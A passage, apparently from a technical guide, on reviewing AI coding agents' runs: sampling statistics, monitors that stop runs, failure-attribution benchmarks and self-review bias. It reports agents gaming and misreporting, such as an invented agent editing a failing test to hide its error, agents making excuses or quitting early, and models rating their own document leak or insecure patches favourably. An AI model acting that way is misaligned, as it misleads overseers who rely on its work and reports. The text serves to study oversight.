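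The overall success rate fell by nine points, even though the agent did better on both kinds of ticket, because hard tickets went from a quarter of the work to half. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A reviewer who saw only the overall rate might blame a recent prompt edit and undo a harmless change.

To compare the two months fairly, the company can apply month two's success rates to month one's mix of tickets, which was three-quarters easy and one-quarter hard. With that mix, the agent would have succeeded on 0.75 × 92 + 0.25 × 45 = 80.25 percent of tickets in month two, compared with 77.5 percent in month one.

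The table gives only weak evidence that the agent improved, because chance alone could easily produce gains of two and five points with this many tickets. Chance would rarely produce a nine-point fall in the total, and the table shows that the mix explains that fall.

The comparison also depends on when the tickets are labeled. If someone marks tickets as hard after the agent has failed on them, the success rate on easy tickets will rise even if the agent hasn't improved. Labels made in advance are better but still rough, since what is hard for a person may not be hard for an agent. Bai and colleagues found only a modest relationship between experts' difficulty ratings and agents' token use. The company could also sort tickets by customer or by the part of the software they concern, and might find another change in the mix that sorting by difficulty missed.

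### What a month without incidents can rule out

Suppose the company most fears that the agent will delete a customer's data, and that this happened in none of the month's 400 runs. The true rate of deletions could still be above zero. If the chance of a deletion in each run is *p*, the chance of 400 runs without one is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.0075, or 0.75 percent. At any higher rate, 400 runs without a deletion would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so 0.75 percent is a 95 percent upper bound on the true rate.

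The rule of three is a shortcut for estimating the upper bound on the incident rate, which is about 3/*n* after *n* runs without an incident. A rate of 0.75 percent would mean about 36 deletions in a year of 4,800 runs, which few companies would accept. To bring the bound down to 0.1 percent, the invented company would need about 3,000 runs without an incident, which would take seven and a half months.

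The rule assumes that the runs are independent and share the same underlying risk. An agent with a memory store can break both assumptions, because one bad note can affect every later run. The count also has to restart when the model or harness changes. Finally, the rule assumes that somebody would have noticed an incident. If the company's checks catch only half of all deletions, a month with none detected is compatible with a true rate of about 1.5 percent.

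### Flagged runs and random runs

Reviewers naturally begin with runs that look suspicious. In the invented company, a script flags 40 of the 400 runs because the customer reopened the ticket, a test failed at the end, or the cost was unusually high. An engineer reads all 40 and finds a real fault in 20 of them.

The company can't calculate the fault rate for all 400 runs from the 40 it flagged. Half of those 40 were faulty, but the company picked them because they looked bad. Dividing the 20 faulty runs by all 400 gives 5 percent, which assumes that the other 360 had no faults. The run with the altered refund test could be one of those 360, since it ended with every test passing and a closed ticket.

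So the engineer also reads 60 of the 360 unflagged runs, chosen at random, and finds 3 with faults. Each sampled run represents six unflagged runs, so about 18 of the 360 are probably faulty. Adding the 20 already found gives about 38 faulty runs out of 400, or 9.5 percent, nearly twice the first estimate.

The estimate is rough because, with 3 faults in 60 runs, the true share among unflagged runs could plausibly be from about 1 to 14 percent, which puts the overall rate between about 6 and 17.5 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range. The flagged runs are still worth reading, because half of them led to something the company could fix, compared with only one in twenty of the randomly chosen runs.

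### Counters that stop a run

Some counts are useful before a run ends. A harness can tally repeated calls, elapsed time and tokens while the agent works, and stop the run or bring in a person when a count crosses a limit. In the looping TerminalBench-2 runs described earlier, a counter for repeated checks might have saved dozens of steps. Because token use is hard to predict, a running total is also a better guide to cost than an initial estimate. *TokenCast* (2026) combines the two by forecasting how many tokens a run still needs and updating the forecast after each call.

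Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, designed a handover system for low-code agents, which people build with little or no programming. A second, smaller agent watches the first and applies explicit rules with three kinds of trigger:

- **Repetition.** The agent calls the same tool with the same inputs more than a set number of times, such as three.
- **Complexity.** The task needs fine judgment, involves several systems or carries high stakes.
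- **Duration.** The task or a single call takes unusually long.

When a trigger fires, the monitor passes the task to a person, along with the original request, the conversation, any partial results and the current state of the work. It adds a summary of what the agent was trying to do and which trigger fired, so the person doesn't have to start again.

In Xu's test, the agent succeeded in 388 of 512 runs without the monitor (75.8 percent) and in 432 of 517 with it (83.6 percent). Xu credits the monitor with turning potential failures into successes, but only three of the 517 monitored runs involved a handover, and only one of those succeeded. Without that one, the success rate would still have been 83.4 percent. The average run lasted about 10 microseconds without the monitor and 123 with it, far too short for a language model to answer, let alone a person. Something else must have differed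 between the two conditions. The design is sensible, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether handovers help.

A company that tries it should count handovers separately from the agent's own successes. Otherwise, an agent that passed every ticket to a competent engineer would have an excellent success rate. The company should also check how often the counter stops runs that were going well. An agent can edit one file several times because it is thrashing or because it is working carefully, and a limit of three edits would stop it in both cases.

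### A change with several possible causes

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), published in April, reports an unusually large self-review. The developer had asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse the logs of his coding agent, Claude Code, covering 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. File reads per edit fell from 6.6 in the first two weeks to 2.0 in mid-March, and the share of edits to files the agent hadn't recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 percent. Claude attributed the decline to the model reasoning less before acting. Its evidence for the decline came from the logs, and it wrote, "I cannot tell from the inside whether I am thinking deeply or not."

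A member of the Claude Code team at Anthropic, posting as bcherny, disputed part of the explanation. He wrote that one setting the analysis blamed only hid the reasoning from view, so a model that found none in the saved transcripts might wrongly conclude that none had taken place. The local log was not a complete record of the model's reasoning. But Claude had also estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from an encrypted field stored with it, so the objection doesn't refute the whole analysis. In the same reply, bcherny confirmed two changes: in February the model began to decide for itself how long to reason, and in early March the default effort level dropped from high to medium.

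Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three faults: the lower default effort from 4 March, a bug from 26 March that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and a prompt change on 16 April. Because these affected different users at different times, together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. These findings support the developer's general complaint but don't explain his main statistic, because reads per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the last week of January to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of the three faults began.

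Several other causes could have contributed. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the earliest sessions must have come from another model. The developer went from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more, across more projects, which may have changed the mix of work. The baseline also had little data, because Claude had deleted many of the developer's January logs.

The analysis also reports that a script that caught the agent making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. The developer had built the script in response to such incidents, and the analysis doesn't establish that it was running during the earlier period. The analysis also gives the increase per day rather than per request, although requests to the model rose about eightyfold from February to March. The listed categories add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, and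 neither matches the reported total. The behaviour may still have got worse, but these problems make the size of the change hard to trust.

To find a cause, someone has to change one thing and hold the rest constant. Anthropic did this with the prompt change of 16 April, which told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words. Its engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of tests than before. One test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the change.

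### A scoreboard alongside the traces

Controlled tests take a lot of resources, so a reviewer needs good guesses about what to test. *CoTrace* (October 2026) describes a system that gives a reviewing agent both counts and traces. The system alternates between improving a harness and training the model inside it. The reviewer is a separate, more powerful model, so this is not strictly self-review, but the same arrangement would work for an agent that reviews its own runs.

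For each round, a program writes the reviewer a brief with a journal of earlier attempts, the location of the traces, and a scoreboard that shows each task's history and the recent changes to the harness. The brief usually also assigns one failing task as a starting point. The scoreboard can show, for example, that a task began to fail after a certain edit. The reviewer then has to read the trace for evidence of how the edit might have caused the failure, and look for the same problem in at least two other traces if they exist. If the evidence concerns only one task, the brief recommends making no change.

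Every proposal must name a group of similar failures, a causal mechanism, the exact edit, the tasks it should affect and the conditions for undoing it. This turns an explanation into a prediction that can be checked against later counts. A reviewer of the invented agent might propose deleting the note about the time-zone test, predict that skips will fall to their earlier rate of 2.7 percent, and promise to restore the note if they don't.

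The scoreboard should have a margin of error because results vary when the same evaluation is repeated. On the 102 tasks that the researchers used to accept or reject changes, repeated evaluations typically differed by about two tasks. In the worst case, the same harness and model solved 61 tasks once and 66 another time. The system accepts any change that fixes more tasks than it breaks, including one that fixed three and broke one, so some changes may have been accepted by chance. The experiments also don't show how much the scoreboard helped, because no condition gave the reviewer the traces without the scoreboard.

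## Finding the step where a run went wrong

Once a reviewer has found a failed run through counts or a reopened ticket, they look for the step that caused the failure. Researchers call this failure attribution. Suppose company policy in the invented refund ticket required refunds to stay at 10.05, so the run did fail. A reviewer could blame step 18, where the new rounding introduced the wrong refund, or step 41, where the agent hid the error by editing the test. A reviewer who blames step 18 might tell the agent to check what else uses a function before changing it, while one who blames step 41 might add a rule against editing a test that has just failed.

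### Defining the decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Take a failed run and replace the mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one. Keep everything before *t* and adjust everything after it so that it is correct too. If the run now succeeds, step *t* is a decisive error:

Δ(*t*) = 1 if the original run fails and the corrected run succeeds, and 0 otherwise

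If several steps pass this test, the decisive error is the earliest one. In the refund run, a better change at step 18 would have prevented the problem, and repairing the refund code at step 41 would have solved it. Both steps pass, so the decisive error is step 18.

The definition is loose if the later steps can also change until they are correct, because fixing almost any mistake then makes the run succeed, even a mistake the agent later overcame without help. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which the system itself continues from the corrected step. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. It describes a run in which Zhang and colleagues had blamed one step, but the system recovered from that step by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. The run became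 unrecoverable only later, when an agent made up a file path.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) label every uncorrected error that contributed to the failure instead of looking for a single step, because errors often combine and fixing one may not be enough. They also point out that annotators can't check the original single-step definition, since they have no perfect replacement action and can't rerun the task from the corrected step.

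### Why the step is hard to find

A mistake may become visible only many steps after it happens. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) gives the example of a wrong decision at step 7 that shows only at step 50. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longer logs collected by Zhang and colleagues average about 52 steps, with the decisive error at around step 16. Later steps build on the error and often look worse than it does. In one of these logs, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agents spent the following steps trying to recover. A reader looking for the most obvious trouble will mistake one of those attempts for the original error. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination.

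Failed runs also tend to contain many mistakes. In 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share a task, Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures, an average of almost seven per run.

Even experts who read carefully disagree about where a run went wrong. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs for Zhang and colleagues. Each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and they settled these cases by discussion. Barke and colleagues report much closer agreement on 30 runs, with an average κ of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That figure seems to reflect agreement on the kind of failure more than on its exact location. Accuracy scores therefore measure how often a method matches the label people agreed on, and some answers counted as errors may be defensible.

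### Three ways to read a log

The 184 runs form a benchmark called Who&When. In 126 of them, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the task, and the logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, which people designed by hand, and run to as many as 130 steps. All the tasks are questions that require web searches, files or calculations. The researchers asked a language model to name the responsible agent and the decisive step, using three procedures:

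- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The model sees the log one step at a time and says whether the latest step contains a mistake. The search ends at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The model reads the log and says which half contains the mistake. It then receives only that half, and the process repeats until one step is left.

The table gives GPT-4o's results when it did not have the correct answer to the task. Agents reviewing their daily work usually don't have it either.

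| Procedure | Agent, generated teams (%) | Agent, hand-crafted system (%) | Step, generated teams (%) | Step, hand-crafted system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| All at once | 51.1 | 53.4 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 32.8 | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 36.2 | 16.6 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log at once was clearly the best way to find the responsible agent. In the short logs, all three procedures did worse than guessing at identifying the exact step. Knowing the correct answer raised accuracy on those logs to 25.5 percent for step-by-step judging and 24.0 percent for binary search, but hardly helped on the long ones. On logs of more than 90 steps, step accuracy fell to almost zero with every procedure.

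When the model read the whole log at once, the step it chose was within five places of the labeled step in 43 percent of the hand-crafted logs. A near miss like this can still be useful, because a person can quickly read the eleven steps in that range. Step accuracy rose from 7.9 to 12.3 percent when the model combined procedures, first naming an agent from the whole log and then judging only that agent's steps one by one. This also raised token use from about 88,000 to 149,000 per log.

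Binary search fails if even one judgement is wrong, because it then discards the half of the run that contains the mistake, and later judgements can't bring it back. Suppose a run has 64 steps. The search needs six judgements to narrow 64 steps to one. If each judgement is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all six are right in 0.8⁶ ≈ 26 percent of searches. For the whole search to succeed 80 percent of the time, each judgement would have to be right about 96 percent of the time. The mistake also affects the steps after it, so the later half usually looks worse, which makes a wrong judgement more likely.

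Judging step by step has the opposite weakness, because one false alarm can end the search too early. In the refund run, the reviewer would have to approve 17 sound steps before reaching step 18. If it wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound steps, it would reach step 18 only 42 percent of the time (0.95¹⁷).

Even with these weak results, each procedure in the 2025 study correctly identified the agent that made the largest number of decisive errors across all the hand-crafted logs. A company could likewise learn which part of its system fails most often by combining verdicts that are unreliable individually. This works when the mistaken verdicts are scattered, but a reviewer that always blames late steps will produce misleading totals however many runs it reads.

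### Tracing an error back to its source

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the step that introduced an error from those that inherited it. A model first reads the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, and writes down how the work should have gone. It does this before seeing the steps, because steps that follow from an early mistake can look reasonable. It then summarises the log in short sections, keeps the raw text with the summaries, and marks suspicious steps.

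Next, the model labels how each suspicious step relates to later ones. A later step may build on the earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, or the earlier step may have no further effect. In the refund run, the repairs at steps 24 to 37 build on the new rounding rule, so the blame for them goes to step 18. FALAT drops candidates whose effects never reached the final answer and keeps at most three of the rest. For each one, the model judges whether fixing it would have produced the right result. Finally, it compares the top candidate with the two steps on either side.

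FALAT found the exact step in 46.0 percent of the generated logs with MiniMax 2.5 as the reader, and in 29.1 percent of the hand-crafted logs with DeepSeek V3.2. CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a causal graph of the run, scored 37.3 and 10.3 percent with the same models and logs. The dependency labels contributed less than the paper's emphasis on them suggests. In tests with GPT-5.4-Mini, removing them lowered accuracy on the generated logs from 42.0 to 37.3 percent, while removing the layered summaries lowered it to 31.7 percent. This is some evidence for using summaries as an index to a trace rather than a replacement for it.

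AgentRx checks a run against explicit constraints, which it writes from the tool descriptions, the company's policy if there is one, and what has happened so far in the run. Each constraint specifies when it applies and what must then be true. In one example, an agent looks up a product and reports that 11 T-shirt options are available. The check for one constraint counts the options in the tool's reply and finds a different number. Code can check constraints like this one, and a language model checks those that need interpretation. AgentRx logs each violation with its evidence, and a model reads the log and the trace to choose the critical step. The model can disregard a violation that turns out not to matter.

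For the refund ticket, a constraint could allow edits to a test file only if the test has not failed since the last change to the product code. Step 41 would violate this constraint, but step 18 would probably not violate any, because rounding down is a legitimate edit unless someone has written down how refunds work. Constraints help find breaches of known rules, which are often the easiest faults to fix but not always the earliest causes.

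The AgentRx paper reports that the system improved step localisation by an average of 75 percent over earlier work. That figure measures improvement rather than accuracy, and the 170 runs in the main benchmark are labelled with the first unrecoverable failure, so the result can't be compared with FALAT's 46.0 percent.

### Learning from past runs

A company usually has many more runs than labels, and several groups have tried to learn from runs without marking the faulty steps. Their methods use a model's activations, which are available only for models with downloadable weights. The methods also work on a closed model's runs, because an open model can process the text of the log, but the activations then come from the open model rather than the one that produced the run.

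Yeh and colleagues used only successful runs, about 100 of them. They trained a small network, called OAT, to predict the path that activations follow when a task goes well. In a failed run, OAT gives each step an anomaly score, the squared distance between the actual activations and the predicted ones:

*e*ₜ = ‖*h*ₜ − *ĥ*ₜ‖²

When OAT picked three steps per run on Who&When, its picks included the labelled step 45 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for GPT-5's. OAT also took milliseconds once the activations were available, while GPT-5 took more than half a minute. But three random picks from a ten-step log would include the right step 30 percent of the time, and OAT does badly when it has only one guess. In Jin and colleagues' single-guess test, it scored 9.7 percent on the generated logs and 5.2 percent on the hand-crafted ones, while always choosing the first step scored 16.1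 and 1.7 percent. An unusual step isn't necessarily a wrong one, so a model of success is better at narrowing down the candidates than at picking out the error.

SOAP, a system by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, learns from failed runs instead. Most steps in a failed run are ordinary, so the common patterns in the activations mainly describe ordinary work. SOAP gives a high score to steps that fit a selected band of these patterns poorly. To counter downstream contamination, it then adds to each step's score a share of the scores of later steps, weighted by how much attention the model paid to the earlier step when reading the later ones. If the model paid a lot of attention to step 18 when reading several high-scoring later steps, step 18 moves up the ranking.

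SOAP found 47.6 percent of the decisive steps in the generated logs and 34.5 percent in the hand-crafted ones. Passing scores backwards added more than eight points on the generated logs but only about one on the hand-crafted ones, where it should have helped most. The researchers used labelled steps from a fifth of the runs to choose settings such as the band of patterns, so the method is not entirely free of labels.

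Jin and colleagues trained their system, ReCast, on labels from 1,496 failed runs, and it scored 45.4 and 33.3 percent on the original benchmark. On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, it scored 91.4 percent after training on other runs from the same collection. The newer benchmark appears to be much easier, since GPT-5.6 Luna, judging step by step, scored 63.6 percent on the same test runs, about twice its score on the original benchmark's generated logs. ReCast's 91.4 percent is therefore not a sign that the problem is nearly solved, but it does suggest that a company could gain a lot by labelling a sample of its own failures.

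### Do models know more than they answer?

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested whether a model's activations can reveal the decisive step even when its answer doesn't. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations at the end of each step and score how likely that step is to be the decisive one. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found 47.6 percent of the decisive steps in the generated logs, compared with 14.3 percent for the model's own answers under the best of three prompts. The paper describes the difference as knowledge that models have but don't express in their answers.

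Saying that the model "knows" the faulty step may be too strong. The probe learned from labelled examples, and it could have picked up regularities, such as how decisive steps are usually worded, that the model doesn't use to answer the question. A second experiment supports the claim better. Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads (small components that select which earlier text to use) that often focused on the faulty step. When they fed these heads' majority choice into the components that write the answer, the same model's accuracy rose to 30.2 percent. So at least part of the information was in a form the model could use.

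The gap may be narrower in large models, which outsiders can't probe. On the same test logs, GPT-5.6 Terra found 52.4 percent of the decisive steps with ordinary prompting, more than any of the probes. In the paper's results for hand-crafted logs, commercial models scored 25 to 39 percent and none of the seven small models scored above 11 percent, though the paper calls this advantage modest.

### Accuracy in late 2026

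The results below are for the full Who&When benchmark, except that Jin and colleagues left out two of the generated logs. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the labelled step.

| Method and reading model | Tested by | Generated logs (%) | Hand-crafted logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 15.3 | 8.8 |
| Step by step, GPT-5.6 Luna | Jin and colleagues | 32.0 | 19.0 |
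| CHIEF, MiniMax 2.5 | Rafi and colleagues | 37.3 | 17.0 |
| FALAT, MiniMax 2.5 | Rafi and colleagues | 46.0 | 25.9 |
| FALAT, DeepSeek V3.2 | Rafi and colleagues | 38.0 | 29.1 |
| ReCast, Qwen3.5-27B | Jin and colleagues | 45.4 | 33.3 |

Accuracy has roughly tripled since 2025, but the best methods still miss more than half of the decisive steps in short logs and two-thirds in long ones. SOAP and the probes don't belong in the table because their developers tested them on about half of the benchmark, and the choice of half, or some detail of the set-up, affects the scores. GPT-4o judging step by step scored 20.6 and 13.8 percent in the SOAP tests, five points higher than in the original study.

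The small number of logs also limits what anyone can conclude. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on hand-crafted logs, 39.3 percent, or 11 correct answers out of 28. Its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 58 percent.

### Replaying a run with one change

All the methods so far produce untested judgments about the log. Even in FALAT, a model judges whether a fix would have worked but doesn't run anything to find out. In a replay, the harness tests the judgment by restoring the run to a suspected step, changing one thing, letting the agent continue and checking the outcome.

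A single replay proves little because agents behave differently each time. Suppose the invented company restores the refund run to just after step 18 and lets the agent continue 20 times with nothing changed. In 6 of these replays, the agent notices the refund problem and fixes it. The company then changes step 18 so that only new invoices round down, and 15 of 20 replays succeed. The effect of the change is the difference between the two success rates:

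effect = P(success with the change) − P(success without it) = 0.75 − 0.30 = 0.45

With 20 replays on each side, the true effect could plausibly be between about 17 and 73 percentage points. If the company had run only one replay with the change and it had succeeded, that could have been luck, since the agent succeeds 30 percent of the time without the change. Step 41 needs its own comparison, and correcting it might have a larger effect than correcting step 18, even though it came later. The company can use replays to estimate how much each correction would raise the success rate, but not to decide which step deserves the blame.

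Each replay from step 19 to step 60 takes about 42 steps, so the 40 replays used to test one suspected step take about 1,680 steps, as many as 28 complete runs. It therefore makes sense to pick two or three candidates first with a method that takes less computation.

If an engineer writes the perfect patch into step 18 and the run then succeeds, that success is weak evidence of what the agent got wrong, because the engineer did part of the agent's work. Removing something is often a cleaner test. For example, the company can replay the same tickets with and without the note about the time-zone test to see whether the note causes skipped tests.

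Replaying a run also requires restoring the environment to its earlier state. Code is easy to restore, but an email to a customer can't be unsent, and an outside service may return new data. The harness can supply recorded replies for tool calls that match the original run, but after a change the agent may make calls that have no recorded reply. Yeh and colleagues consider replays impractical in most settings for this reason and because they require extra runs. According to Huo and colleagues, current testing frameworks give developers little help with controlling or replaying the random parts of a run. A company that wants to use replays has to save snapshots of files and databases while the agent works.

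### Who did the reading

In most of these tests, the model that read the logs was not the one that produced them. GPT-4o agents produced the runs in Who&When, and the 2026 studies had models such as DeepSeek, MiniMax, Qwen and Claude read them. The results show how hard it is to find a decisive error in a log, but they don't show how well an agent finds its own errors.

The main experiment of 2025 comes closer to self-review, because GPT-4o read logs from GPT-4o agents, but it shows no obvious benefit from using the same model. When judging the hand-crafted logs step by step, OpenAI's o1 found the exact step where a run went wrong in 13.8 percent of cases, against 7.9 percent for GPT-4o. But o1 is a stronger reasoner, which could hide a small advantage from familiarity. To separate the effects of reasoning ability and familiarity, researchers would need several models that each read their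 own runs and one another's. They would also have to account for the possibility that a model is more lenient towards actions it recognises as its own.

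## Bias and overconfidence when an agent judges its own work

Suppose that at the end of the invented refund ticket, the harness asks the agent how likely its change is to be correct, and the agent answers "95 percent". This figure could be too high for two separate reasons. Models tend to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as their own, which researchers call self-attribution bias. They also overestimate how often agents succeed. Starting a new conversation largely removes the bias, but models are still overconfident when they see the finished work there for the first time.

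### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. If the agent gives 50 runs an 80 percent chance each, about 40 of them should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher ratings than failures. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

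AUROC = P(success rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. An agent can be well calibrated but unable to tell its successes from its failures, or the reverse. If the invented agent succeeds on 310 of 400 tickets and says "77.5 percent" every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives successes and failures the same confidence. If it says 99 percent for every success and 98 percent for every failure, its AUROC is 1, but it is badly overconfident about the failures.

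### The same patch in three places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In their main coding test, a model received an issue from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems reported to software projects, and wrote a patch (a set of changes to the code). It then rated how correct the patch was on a ten-point scale, and the project's tests showed whether the patch actually worked. The researchers varied where the patch appeared:

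- **User turn.** The patch appears in a user's message in a new conversation, usually with no mention of who wrote it.
- **Previous turn.** The patch appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

When the model had written the patches itself, AUROC was 0.99 in the user turn, 0.92 in the previous turn and 0.89 in the same turn. This means the model ranked a failing patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a new conversation, and in about 11 of 100 when it rated the patch in the reply that contained it. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of working patches.

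With patches from a different model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both the previous-turn and same-turn formats. This could mislead a company that tests its reviewer on stored patches its agent didn't write, because the reviewer would score almost perfectly in the test and then do worse on the agent's own work. Khullar and colleagues warn that such a test may also lead developers to choose the wrong approval threshold.

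The paper is unclear about which model did the judging. Its text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's. If the caption is right, the comparison between a model's own patches and another's also involves two different judges. The drop from 0.99 to 0.92 and 0.89 doesn't have this problem, because the baseline also used the model's own patches.

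The bias doesn't seem to come from being told who wrote the code. Khullar and colleagues also showed models insecure patches in a user turn with different labels, some attributing the patch to the model itself and some to another model. Average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten. Large shifts appeared only when the patch was in the model's own turn, and they were usually largest when the model had written it. The researchers infer that models recognise their own answers in some way. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger or smaller budget for hidden reasoning didn't consistently change the bias.

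The shifts also affected safety judgments. In one test, the researchers planted code comments instructing the model to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that complied. In one of the settings, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

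These tests were all short and simple. None included a run with dozens of steps or with compaction, so the size of the bias at step 60 of the refund ticket is unknown. The direction of the bias can also vary. When the researchers presented other writers' essays as the models' own, seven of the ten models became harsher on average, Gemma 3 27B by 2.4 points.

### Errors that models correct only for someone else

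In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and often did worse after trying. The models they tested are long out of date. Researchers have since asked a narrower question: whether models fail to correct errors because they can't recognise them or because they don't try.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by inserting the same error either into a user's message or into the model's own reply. One example was the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. If a model corrects the user but carries on after "its own" mistake, it can't be short of knowledge. Tsui calls this failure the self-correction blind spot and measures it like this:

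blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

Across 14 open models that don't reason in writing before they answer, the blind spot averaged 64.5 percent. With a blind spot of that size, a model that reached the right answer after 80 percent of users' errors would do so after only about 28 percent of its own. Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was smaller, at 41.4 percent.

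Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the usual training examples for such models, which contain almost no corrections, while those used for reasoning models contain many. Extra training on just 5,306 examples of error correction supports this explanation, since it reduced the blind spot by 76.0 percent.

However, Tsui planted these errors, and many were easy to see. When Tsui presented models' real mistakes as a user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the others. A new conversation helps with errors that a model can recognise, but it may be unable to recognise many of its real errors.

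### Overconfidence in a new conversation

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave coding agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark whose required changes average 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent using the same model then reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct. This reviewer received the task and the patch, but not the first agent's conversation. It could read the changed code but couldn't run it.

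| Model | Predicted success (%) | Actual success (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73 | 35 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 | 0.55 |

All three predictions were far too high, and the reviewers could barely tell good patches from bad ones. The AUROC values are imprecise because there were only 100 tasks. The 95 percent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes chance performance (0.5). Reviewers were also more likely to overrate failing attempts than to underrate successful ones. Across all the methods in the study, they gave 62 percent of failing attempts at least a 70 percent chance of success, but gave only 11 percent of successful attempts less than a 30 percent chance.

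Self-attribution bias can't explain much of this, since the models reviewed the patch in a new conversation as somebody else's work. One possible cause is that a finished patch looks convincing. For a task in the web browser qutebrowser, an agent that had seen only the task and the code predicted a 45 percent chance of success, because a solution depended on the exact name of a setting in Chromium, which qutebrowser is built on. A reviewer that saw the finished patch predicted 82 percent, but the patch failed. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for predictions made before the work than for reviews made after it (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, in the order of the table), though the differences could be due to chance. The early predictions were also overconfident, with Gemini's averaging 99 percent.

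Kaddour and colleagues also asked for estimates when a run was 25, 50 and 75 percent complete. Claude's average fell from 58 to 37 to 17 percent, ending below its actual success rate of 27 percent. GPT's fell from 67 to 47 percent. Confidence fell by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, and for Claude it fell slightly more in the successful ones, so the drop was not a useful warning. If the invented company had used falling estimates to stop runs early, it would have stopped many that were going well.

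Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found a different pattern when they asked the working agent itself for an estimate after every tool call. They tested ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of the benchmark. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Self-attribution bias would lead an agent that reviews its own conversation to grow more confident, but the two studies also used different models and tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive.

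### Why one study found 0.99 and the other about 0.55

In a new conversation, the models in Khullar and colleagues' study could tell working patches from failing ones almost perfectly, while those in Kaddour and colleagues' study could hardly do it. Several differences between the studies' designs could explain the gap.

The most likely explanation is that the patches were produced differently. In the first study, a model wrote each patch in one pass, from the issue and the relevant code, and couldn't run anything. Some of the failing patches are probably easy to spot, because they miss the point of the issue or contain a plain mistake. In the second study, an agent worked with tools for up to about 15 minutes. That gave it time to fix the mistakes it could recognise, so the mistakes left in its patches tend to be ones it couldn't. A reviewer that uses the same model then has to find errors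 that the model has already missed.

Task difficulty probably matters too. SWE-bench Pro requires changes to several files, so a reviewer has more to check and can more easily overlook a fault. To avoid easy cases, the first study used issues that an older 70-billion-parameter Llama model had failed to solve, but those issues may still be easy for GPT-5 to judge. Some models may also have been trained on the public solutions to SWE-bench issues.

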